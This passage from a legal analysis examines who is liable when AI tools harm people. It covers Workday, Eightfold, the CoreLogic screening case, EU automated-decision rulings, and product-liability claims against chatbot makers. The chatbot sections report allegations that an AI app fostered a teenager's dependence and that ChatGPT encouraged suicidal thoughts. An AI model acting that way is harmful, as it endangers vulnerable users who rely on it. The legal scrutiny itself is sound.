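Workday's broadest argument is that the federal discrimination statutes do not regulate software vendors. It objected that the agency theory would make part of those statutes pointless, because Congress would not have needed to regulate employment agencies separately if every agent of an employer was already covered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that the two categories cover different functions, and that a company can be in one without being in the other. An employment agency finds candidates, and the law forbids it to refuse referrals for a prohibited reason. An employer's agent performs the employer's own functions, such as rejecting applicants, so the employer's prohibitions apply to it.

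Workday's argument from *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, the Ninth Circuit decision that protects individual supervisors from liability, is stronger than its late appearance in the case suggests. Judge Lin distinguished the policy reasons in *Miller*, but the Ninth Circuit also endorsed the reading that Congress included agents in the definition of "employer" to make employers vicariously liable for what their agents do. If that is all the word "agent" does, a vendor's size and independence are irrelevant. Judge Lin's reading fits the statutory wording better, but the Ninth Circuit may not agree that *Miller*'s reasoning applies only to individual employees.

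Workday has since turned the argument into one about evidence. On November 10, 2026, it opposed a class action for job applicants and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It said that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. On that account, a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

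This version is more dangerous to the plaintiffs than the claim that the statutes never cover vendors. Even if a vendor can be an agent, the argument goes, the question is too individual for a group lawsuit. Few applicants could afford to litigate a single rejection against a company of Workday's size. Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for March 9, 2027.

### Age claims by job applicants

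Workday also argues that the age statute does not let job applicants sue over neutral practices that have a disparate impact on older people. Applicants can sue an employer that rejects them because of their age. The dispute over neutral practices depends on the meaning of one sentence in the statute.

That sentence makes it unlawful for an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would "deprive any individual of employment opportunities" or otherwise harm "his status as an employee," because of age. AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, argued in a brief supporting the plaintiffs that "any individual" must include people who do not yet have the job, because Congress used the narrower word "employee" elsewhere. AARP also relied on *Griggs*, which concerned the same wording in Title VII, and on *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), where the Court said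 that even "employee" can sometimes mean someone other than a current employee.

The other reading rests on the words "his employees." An employer that rejects the clerk has not classified an employee, and she has no status as an employee for it to harm. The preceding provision mentions refusing to hire, which suggests that Congress knew how to cover hiring when it wanted to. Congress also added applicants to the parallel sentence in Title VII in 1972, but not to the age statute.

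Two appeals courts have adopted the narrower reading, each with its full bench sitting, while the main authority on the other side is a trial court decision. The Eleventh Circuit ruled first, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016), where recruiting guidelines had steered reviewers away from applicants with eight to ten years of sales experience. The Seventh Circuit followed in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), where a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job that asked for no more than seven years of experience and the company hired a 29-year-old. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. The trial court decision, *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), came from the same California district as *Mobley*. AARP's foundation helped represent the plaintiff in *Rabin*, so it is using its brief to defend a ruling it helped to win.

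Workday raised this point too late at the 2024 hearing, then raised it properly in January 2026 with a new argument. The EEOC reads the age statute to cover applicants, and under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, courts had deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Chang explains that Workday portrayed *Rabin* as resting on that deference, which the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*. Workday also pointed out that Congress had considered bills to protect applicants expressly but had not passed them.

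Judge Lin rejected both points in March 2026. HR Dive reported her view that *Rabin* had not depended on deference, and that courts may still find an agency's reading persuasive under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). She found the EEOC's longstanding position persuasive. She also noted that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments about failed bills. A bill can fail because legislators think existing law already covers the issue.

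*Loper Bright* probably matters less here than the attention to it suggests. Even before 2024, when *Chevron* was still good law, a court that found the text clear had no reason to defer to the agency, and the Eleventh Circuit ruled against applicants because it thought the text was clear. The *Skidmore* support is also less secure than it looks, because its weight depends partly on an agency's consistency and would shrink if the EEOC changed its position.

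On March 27, 2026, Workday asked for permission to take the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. Federal law allows such an appeal if the case depends on a legal question about which judges could reasonably disagree and an early answer might end the lawsuit sooner. Two appeals courts had disagreed with a trial court on the question, which strongly supported Workday's claim of reasonable disagreement. The plaintiffs then filed a new complaint, and Workday argued in a further brief, described in Mealey's *Workday* (2026), that an appeal was still needed. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Judge Lin refused permission in early July because the age collective already had provisional certification and discovery was under way, so an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation." Her ruling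 was about timing, so Workday can raise the question again after a final judgment, and it may be its best argument on appeal.

If Workday wins on this point, the federal age claims of all 15,000 people fail, while the race, sex and disability claims continue. But the win would not show that the deployer is liable, because the same reading would protect the hospital from a federal disparate impact claim by the clerk. She would then have no one to sue under federal law unless she could prove that someone intended to exclude older people.

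### California law and applicants elsewhere

California's employment discrimination law could partly fill that gap, which is one reason Workday fought to keep it out of the case. Workday argued that the law does not protect applicants who live and apply for jobs outside the state. That argument failed in June 2026, once the plaintiffs had tied the screening to Workday's California headquarters. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute that it designed and controlled its tools there.

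At a hearing a week before the ruling, Judge Lin called Workday's position "odd". According to Eslinger (2026), in *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, she said it would apparently subject the company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. If the applicant's location determines which law applies, a vendor with customers everywhere has to follow the laws of every place where applicants are located. Her June ruling does not free Workday from that burden, since other states can still apply their own laws to harm suffered within their borders.

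### What changed in federal enforcement

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which announced a federal policy of eliminating disparate impact liability and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The EEOC had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website on January 27. These steps took away much of the federal help that a plaintiff like the clerk might have expected. Ordinarily, the EEOC can investigate her complaint at no cost to her and bring its own lawsuit. Lawyers at Fisher Phillips, a firm that represents employers, predicted few or no new federal cases of this kind.

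A president cannot repeal statutes by executive order, and this order left the right to sue intact. Judge Lin let the age-bias collective action go forward 23 days after the president signed the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Fisher Phillips expected more suits by private plaintiffs and state agencies as federal enforcement declined.

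Neither change shifts responsibility between the vendor and the deployer. The withdrawn guidance had said employers could be liable for a vendor's tool, so removing it did not particularly support the vendors' position. Meanwhile, some states have made the deployer's responsibility more explicit. Connecticut's SB 5, for example, bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

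### Cases against the business that used the software

The EEOC's suit against iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, is an easy case for the view that the deployer is liable. The agency alleged in 2022 that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. One rejected applicant reportedly reapplied with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 rejected applicants.

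The alleged rule in *iTutorGroup* was a simple age cutoff that the company chose, though reports often describe the case as the first AI hiring settlement. The case closely resembles Judge Lin's spreadsheet example, in which even she would not hold the vendor liable. No court ruled on the claims or decided who is liable when a vendor's model produces the disparity. The claims also alleged intentional discrimination, which the 2025 executive order does not affect.

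*Harper v. Sirius XM Radio* is closer to Mobley's situation. Arshon Harper, a Black applicant, sued the broadcaster in a Michigan federal court in August 2025. He alleged that he had applied for about 150 of its technology jobs and received one interview, and that its screening software relied on details such as schools and zip codes that can stand in for race. He did not sue iCIMS, the vendor that supplied the software. Because he sued the employer, he does not have to prove that a vendor is anyone's agent, but he can challenge only how one company hires. He still has to show that the software, rather than the recruiters, caused the rejections.

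In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the deployer lost on the merits. Jake Moffatt was arranging to fly after his grandmother died when the airline's website chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission." It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

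The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. The tribunal rejected the defense that the software was responsible, but because Moffatt had sued only the airline, it did not decide whether a company that supplies a chatbot could also be liable. Air Canada was also in a weaker position than most deployers, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and gave a customer information about the airline's own fares.

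### The landlord's decision in *CoreLogic*

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* gives vendors better support, because the vendor was the defendant and the judge heard the evidence. In 2016, Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had been severely disabled in an accident, to move into her apartment. Her landlord's management company searched criminal records using CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product, which reported a disqualifying record, and the company turned him down. The record was a shoplifting charge from before the accident, which prosecutors had later dropped. Arroyo and a fair housing group sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination, arguing in part that criminal screening disproportionately excludes Black and Latino applicants.

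In 2019 the trial judge, Vanessa Bryant, refused to dismiss the case. She found it plausible that the landlord had in effect handed the decision to CoreLogic's software, much as Judge Lin would find in *Mobley* five years later. In July 2023, after a trial, she ruled for CoreLogic on the housing discrimination claims. The evidence showed that the management company chose which kinds of offenses CrimSAFE should flag and how far back it should look. CoreLogic reported whether a record matched those settings, and the management company decided how to respond. The plaintiffs won only on a separate claim under the federal law on consumer reports, about access to Mikhail Arroyo's file.

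They appealed to the Second Circuit, which can overturn the trial judge's reading of the housing statute. Her finding about who made the decision is harder to overturn, because appeals courts generally defer to trial judges on facts.

*CoreLogic* shows why the July 2024 order in *Mobley* is not a finding about Workday. In both cases, the claim that customers had delegated decisions to the vendor survived a motion to dismiss, but in Connecticut the evidence did not support it. The products also differ. CrimSAFE, as Judge Bryant described it, compared records with categories the landlord had selected, which makes it close to the spreadsheet in Judge Lin's distinction. A tool that makes its own estimate of how well a payroll clerk matches a job leaves the employer with less of the decision. Judge Lin could accept everything Judge Bryant found about CrimSAFE and still hold a vendor like Workday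 liable if the evidence shows that employers relied on scores whose criteria they had not chosen.

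## The view that whoever scores people owes them duties directly

Even if the payroll clerk never finds evidence that the tool rates older people lower, she might have a claim against the vendor. Under this view, a company that compiles information about people and sells assessments of them owes those people accuracy, disclosure and a chance to correct mistakes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), passed in 1970, imposes similar duties on background-check companies. If the act covers the vendor, the clerk does not have to show that the vendor was the hospital's agent or that its tool discriminates. The main issue in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether the act covers companies that score job applications. The judge in that case has heard argument on a motion to dismiss.

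### Consumer reports and the companies that sell them

The act covers more than credit. A consumer report is any information that a consumer reporting agency communicates bearing on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, or meant to be used, to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a company that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports to third parties.

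Each of the two definitions relies on the other, so whether a company meets them depends largely on its purpose. For example, a newspaper that profiles a banker gives readers information about his character, but not to help anyone decide whether to hire him.

The act also exempts a report containing information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the consumer and whoever makes the report. If the clerk's last employer tells the hospital that she was often late, it has not made a consumer report, because it is describing its own dealings with her.

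Congress was thinking about more than unpaid bills when it passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, on a company that held files on 45 million people, including details of their drinking and affairs that came largely from neighbors. It also quotes a warning from the debates that computers could reduce a person's character to "impersonal 'blips.'" This history supports reading the act broadly, but a court must still decide whether a résumé score meets the act's definitions.

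### What the vendor and the hospital would have to do

If the act applies, the vendor cannot give the hospital a report until the hospital certifies that it has told the clerk and obtained her permission, will follow the rules before rejecting her, and will not use the report to break discrimination law. The vendor must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy," show the clerk her file and its sources if she asks, and investigate anything she disputes. It must generally leave out adverse information more than seven years old, except for criminal convictions.

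The hospital must tell the clerk about the report in a separate document. If it intends to reject her partly because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a description of her rights. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer must then wait a reasonable period before it acts, and send a further notice when it does. Derek Mobley says Unum rejected him 55 minutes after he applied. If a consumer report contributed to that rejection, it would be very hard to reconcile the timing with the required wait.

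The plaintiffs in *Kistler* go further and argue that a low ranking is itself an adverse action. On that reading, a hospital with 300 applicants might have to send notices to most of them before a recruiter had opened any of the applications. The act covers employment decisions other than rejection, but it is doubtful that a score is a decision before the employer acts on it.

These duties also work better for facts than for predictions. The clerk can prove that the vendor has the wrong graduation year for her, but it is much less clear how she would prove that a rating of 2.5 out of 5 is inaccurate. The act also lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when a consumer asks to see her file, so she might receive the data behind her score but not the score. She is more likely to see the score in the copy of the report that the hospital must send her before rejecting her.

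### The claims against Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court on January 20, 2026. Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, had applied to PayPal. Bhaumik had applied to Microsoft, which sent her an automated rejection two days later. Like Mobley, they sued the vendor but not the employers.

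Their target is Eightfold's Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. According to the complaint, which relies on a post by an Eightfold engineer, the system works as follows:

1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's work history, so that it can recognize similar jobs with different titles.
2. The system calculates more specific features, such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, her resemblance to people who have done the job well, and how likely she is to join a company like this one.
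3. It combines these features into a prediction of success, based on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes are known.

The plaintiffs should fairly easily be able to show that this information bears on "personal characteristics." They quote a privacy policy in which Eightfold lists inferences about applicants' "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes." Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the platform allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert." A prediction that Kistler would do badly at a particular job is information about Kistler, even though Eightfold's literature describes the Match Score as a match between a candidate and a job rather than a stand-alone score for the candidate. The employment purpose should be even easier to show, because employers buy the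 scores to help choose whom to interview.

The hard element is whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information to supply reports to third parties. The plaintiffs say it adds material from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub to what applicants submit, and its privacy policy is decent evidence for that. They also allege that it collects location data, device activity and cookies, but they allege that it did so in their own cases only "upon information and belief," meaning they suspect it and hope to prove it in discovery. A general privacy policy does not show which data went into either woman's score.

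Eightfold denies the allegations. It told HR Brew that it collects what applicants choose to submit, along with data its customers authorize by contract, and that candidates can view the information and correct errors (*AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data*, 2026). The plaintiffs say they had no such opportunity.

Eightfold moved the case to the federal district court that covers San Francisco and asked the judge to dismiss it. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled when the firm wrote about a month later. On November 25, Mills still described the case only by its allegations. So no court has decided whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency or whether it broke the law.

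### Whether a score of someone's own application is a report

According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold mainly argues that the act does not cover software that analyzes applicants' own submissions for an employer's internal use. If a hospital recruiter read the clerk's résumé and wrote "weak match" on it, nobody would call the note a consumer report. On Eightfold's account, the hospital does the same thing with a better tool when it uses the software. In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026) makes the related argument that vendors of this kind build tools, and that legislators should decide whether to regulate them as reporting agencies.

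Eightfold's most helpful precedent is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, licensed software to them for checking whether a loan met its requirements. The software had wrongly treated a couple's earlier short sale as a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. It reasoned that the lenders assembled and evaluated the information when they used the tool, and that Fannie Mae's purpose was to help them sell it loans. Eightfold moved *Kistler* from state to federal court, where the judge must follow that decision.

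The plaintiffs can argue that *Zabriskie* is different because Fannie Mae wanted to buy loans, while Eightfold sells assessments of people. They can also argue that Fannie Mae's software used information that came through the lender, while Eightfold allegedly adds information about the applicant that the employer never had. The fact that Eightfold wrote the scoring rules does not distinguish the case by itself, because Fannie Mae wrote its rules too.

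An earlier case about LinkedIn helps both sides. According to the law firm Mintz (2015), LinkedIn's "Reference Search" for employers found people in the recruiter's network who had worked at the same company as the applicant at the same time. A federal trial judge dismissed the applicants' FCRA claims, with permission to amend them, partly because the job histories came from LinkedIn's own dealings with its members, who had posted them to share them. Eightfold can say that its applicants also handed over their information voluntarily. But LinkedIn passed on what members had written about themselves, whereas Eightfold's applicants did not supply their own scores, such as a 2 out of 5.

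An assessment of material that a person supplied herself can, it seems, still be a report on her, contrary to the strong form of the objection. Suppose the hospital sent the clerk's cover letter to a handwriting analyst, who replied that the writer was unreliable. The analyst would have used only what the clerk supplied, but would still have sold the hospital information about her character. The act covers companies that assemble *or* evaluate information, and its definition of a report does not require the information to come from someone else.

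The exemption for a company's own dealings with the consumer does not clearly protect Eightfold either. It does not apply if the applicant's dealings were with PayPal, because Eightfold made the report. Eightfold could answer that both plaintiffs applied through pages connected to its own website. It would then have to show that the score contains information "solely" about those dealings, which is difficult if any of that information came from GitHub.

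Under *Zabriskie*, the claim is still weak against a vendor that compares a résumé with a job posting and uses no other data. The clerk's vendor appears to do just that, so her case would be considerably weaker than Kistler's. If the plaintiffs win, it will probably be because of the outside data, and a vendor could then avoid the act by giving up that data. The clerk would still lack the act's protections, but vendors would at least have stopped collecting information about people without their knowledge.

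### The withdrawn guidance and willful violations

In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the FCRA, issued a circular on algorithmic scores for workers. As the plaintiffs quote it, a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The circular also covered a company that generated scores with data from public sources or from employers other than the one receiving the report. Even this broad reading depended on the use of outside data, so it offered little to a person scored only on her own application. FindLaw reports that the Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025.

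The rescission did not change the statute, but it may affect damages. A person can recover $100 to $1,000 without proving loss, and possibly punitive damages, but only if the violation was willful. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that willful violations include reckless ones, but that a company is not reckless if it followed a reasonable, though mistaken, reading of an unclear provision. The Court considered whether an appeals court or the responsible agency had warned the company against that reading.

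The plaintiffs cite the circular as such a warning, but the applications they describe in detail date from July and December 2025. Eightfold can say that by then the government had rescinded the circular and the nearest Ninth Circuit decision favored the company. The plaintiffs could therefore prove that the act applies and still not collect statutory damages, because someone who proves only negligence has to prove her actual losses.

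### The California statute

The plaintiffs also rely on California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975, for a proposed class of California residents, and on the state's unfair competition law. The act resembles the FCRA but covers companies that collect, compile or transmit information about a person's character or personal characteristics, not only those that assemble or evaluate it. This broader coverage may help the plaintiffs if a defendant says it only processes data for its customers.

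The California law also allows much larger awards. A company that violates it owes the person her actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, even if the violation was not willful. The complaint quotes this provision with an ellipsis where the law makes an exception for class actions. Because of that exception, the plaintiffs cannot simply multiply $10,000 by the number of Californians whom Eightfold scored. But $10,000 plus legal fees might make it worthwhile for one Californian with a lawyer to sue alone.

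### Compared with a discrimination claim

A disparate impact claim depends on data about other applicants, but under the FCRA the clerk would mostly need evidence that the vendor sold a report on her and skipped the required steps. Kistler and Bhaumik do not identify any errors in their scores. Their federal claim is that Eightfold never obtained the employers' certifications, never told employers about their duties, and did not control what went into the reports or who used them. Eightfold cannot defend against that claim by showing that the score was fair or that it predicts performance well.

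Class members can also prove such a claim together more easily. Workday argues that a court would have to examine each employer's decision separately, but a missing certification is the same for everyone who applied to that employer. If a million applicants each received the federal minimum of $100, the total would be $100 million. Using Eightfold's database of a billion profiles for this calculation, as the National Law Review suggests, exaggerates the risk, because the proposed class includes only US residents who applied for US jobs and were evaluated by Eightfold. The plaintiffs have said only that the class has more than 100 members.

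In federal court each class member must also have suffered a concrete harm. According to Orrick (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in January 2026 that class members seeking money must establish this harm at summary judgment, though they need not prove that a jury would have to agree with them. The case concerned a denied life insurance application. An applicant whose score reached an employer has a much better argument than one whose score nobody received. If the named plaintiffs had suffered no such harm, the judge would normally send the case back to state court, where the federal requirement does not apply.

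A discrimination claim against the hospital can win the clerk more than an FCRA claim, including the job and lost wages. To recover lost wages under the FCRA, she would have to show that she would probably have been hired if she had seen and corrected the report. A vendor could also follow every FCRA procedure while its tool kept rating older applicants lower.

Another advantage of consumer-reporting claims is that Section 230 does not always bar them. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit allowed some to proceed.

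### Scores as decisions in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any company that handles personal data, so a claimant under it does not have to show that the vendor belongs to a category like "consumer reporting agency." Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision.

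The EU Court of Justice held on December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a large German credit-scoring company, how it calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weightings secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court rejected that argument, reasoning that otherwise only the lender would owe the woman an explanation, even though only SCHUFA could give one. Judge Lin reasoned similarly in *Mobley* when she worried that nobody would be liable for a tool whose bias only the vendor knew about.

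The EU court was answering questions from a German court, which had reported that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The EU court did not set a minimum level of reliance on the score, and it left the German court to decide whether national law authorized SCHUFA's scoring. The case was not about hiring, but its reasoning extends easily to it. Later that month, Austria's highest administrative court applied the reasoning to software that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work for the public employment service, and told the lower court to examine how far the service's advisers relied on the result.

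The court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, though it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The payroll clerk could use such a right to learn whether the older payroll program had lowered her rating, which the FCRA does not clearly entitle her to know.

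EU courts would also reject the argument that a score of someone's application is not about the applicant. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data.

SCHUFA's liability still depends on what its customers do. If the hospital's recruiters gave the score little weight, the vendor would not have made a decision under Article 22, although the clerk could still ask for her data and have errors corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An employer with thousands of applications would find the contract exception much easier to use. The proposal concerned when automated decisions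 are lawful, and did not reverse the ruling that a score can be such a decision.

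## The view that an AI system is a product and its maker answers for defects

None of the theories so far clearly makes the company that trained the underlying model liable to the payroll clerk. Product liability might, because it can apply to the makers of finished products and components even when the injured person never dealt with them. Supporters of this view compare AI companies to carmakers, which design a product once and sell it in large numbers to people who cannot inspect it. They argue that the maker should pay when the design injures someone. A federal judge in Florida has accepted that a chatbot app can be a product. But that case, like most of those that followed it, was about a death, and the theory is much harder to apply to someone who lost a job.

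### Strict liability and defects

A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, while a company that provides a service is usually liable only for negligence. If a rung snaps on a new ladder, the manufacturer has to pay the person who fell, however carefully it ran its factory. An inspector who missed the flaw would have to pay only if he had been careless. Software companies would much rather be treated as service providers.

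The difference matters to the clerk because most evidence of carelessness is inside the company, in test results and messages between engineers. With a strict liability claim, she could focus on the tool's defects. She also would not have to be the vendor's customer. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), for example, the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders.

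A person suing over harm from an AI system would have to show that the system was defective. A product has a manufacturing defect when one item, such as a single ladder, differs from its own design. This rarely happens with software because every customer gets the same code, so lawsuits over AI are about defective designs and missing warnings.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, make this argument about ChatGPT. The argument should appeal to a jury, since few parents expect a program that helps with homework to encourage suicidal thoughts. The test works less well where people have no settled expectations, such as how a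 chatbot should behave in the fourth hour of a conversation about conspiracies. When jurors can't tell from everyday experience what consumers would expect, California courts require them to use the risk-utility test instead.

Under that test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Much of the argument is usually about whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost. A chatbot could, for instance, end the conversation or alert a person when a user keeps mentioning suicide. The company might answer that this would also cut off novelists, nurses and lonely people who only want to talk. In many states the plaintiff has to prove that a better design was available. But in California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits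 outweigh its risks.

If the clerk could use this test, she would look for the versions of the tool that the vendor tried and dropped. A version that matched applicants to jobs equally well without marking down older payroll programs would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative.

In a failure-to-warn case, the plaintiff argues that the maker should have disclosed a danger and that a warning would have prevented the injury. The second part is difficult for the clerk because a warning about the tool's results for older applicants would have gone to the hospital, and she would have to show that the hospital would have acted on it.

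### Software as a service or as information

Until recently, courts mostly assumed that software was not a product, according to the lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). That assumption has several sources, some of which apply to AI better than others.

Product law developed around physical objects. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which most states followed when they adopted strict liability, gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption," but adds that other things, such as electricity, can qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. The physical requirement looks arbitrary for software, because a program that came on a disc and one opened in a browser can contain the same mistake and do the same damage.

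Many software companies also host their programs, change them every few weeks and charge by the month, which looks more like providing a service than selling a product. But their customers do not get individual professional attention. Millions of people may use the same model, which is close to the mass distribution that originally persuaded courts to adopt strict liability.

The most serious objection is that software often conveys information, and courts do not treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested in passing that software that fails to yield its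 intended result might be like the charts. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied the rule about ideas to video games, movies and websites that the plaintiffs blamed for a school shooting.

Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, argued both that its app was a service and that product law does not cover "intangible content and ideas", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

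A dangerous chatbot answer looks more like a design failure than the mushroom encyclopedia's error did, although the comparison with books and films is natural because a chatbot produces words. The encyclopedia's publisher could have had an expert check the page before printing it. Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and the company can make the answers safer only by changing the system that generates them.

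### What *Garcia* decided

The first important test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI at 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it, withdrew from his family and fell in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the chatbot. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. They all asked the judge to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

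Judge Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But she relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The Florida trial court in that case held that the app was a product because the man's claims arose from a defect in the app rather than the ideas in it.

Some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, such as sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. She alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

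The distinction between design and expression is not always clear. The judge acknowledged that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but wrote that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." By that reasoning, a plaintiff could trace almost any harmful answer to a design choice, because design and training produce the answers. A stricter judge could just as easily treat a character's stutter as expression. An age check is much more clearly design, since it has no message of its own.

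Commentators have disagreed about what the judge decided. Mealey's reported that the chatbot was a product, that its output was not protected speech and that Google's involvement made it liable. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* has a similarly broad title. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* is more accurate, because it keeps the condition that the defect must arise from the app's design. On speech, she said only that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She made no finding that Google was liable.

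Her treatment of Google is nevertheless the part of the order that matters most to model developers. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying the app. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration makes the product defective. The judge said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies used technology Google had made public. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged more, including that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and provided computing power without which the app could not exist.

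In the clerk's case, the developer sold a screening vendor access to a general-purpose model on standard terms. The developer probably did not participate in the integration, so the clerk would have to show that the model was defective before the vendor built anything on it. That is difficult because the same model also drafts emails and summarizes contracts, and the vendor chose to use it to rate people.

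Garcia's failure to warn claim went forward because she alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the danger. The judge also let her claims for negligence and deceptive trade practices proceed, and neither depends on whether the app is a product. On the negligence claim, the judge reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

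The law professor Eric Goldman warned soon after the order that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). *Garcia* settled before trial, on January 7, 2026, according to the anonymous website swspeech.pages.dev, so its outcome will not show whether he was right. Nobody proved that the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's distinction between design and ideas. Other judges may follow her order, but it does not bind them.

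### The injury cases against OpenAI

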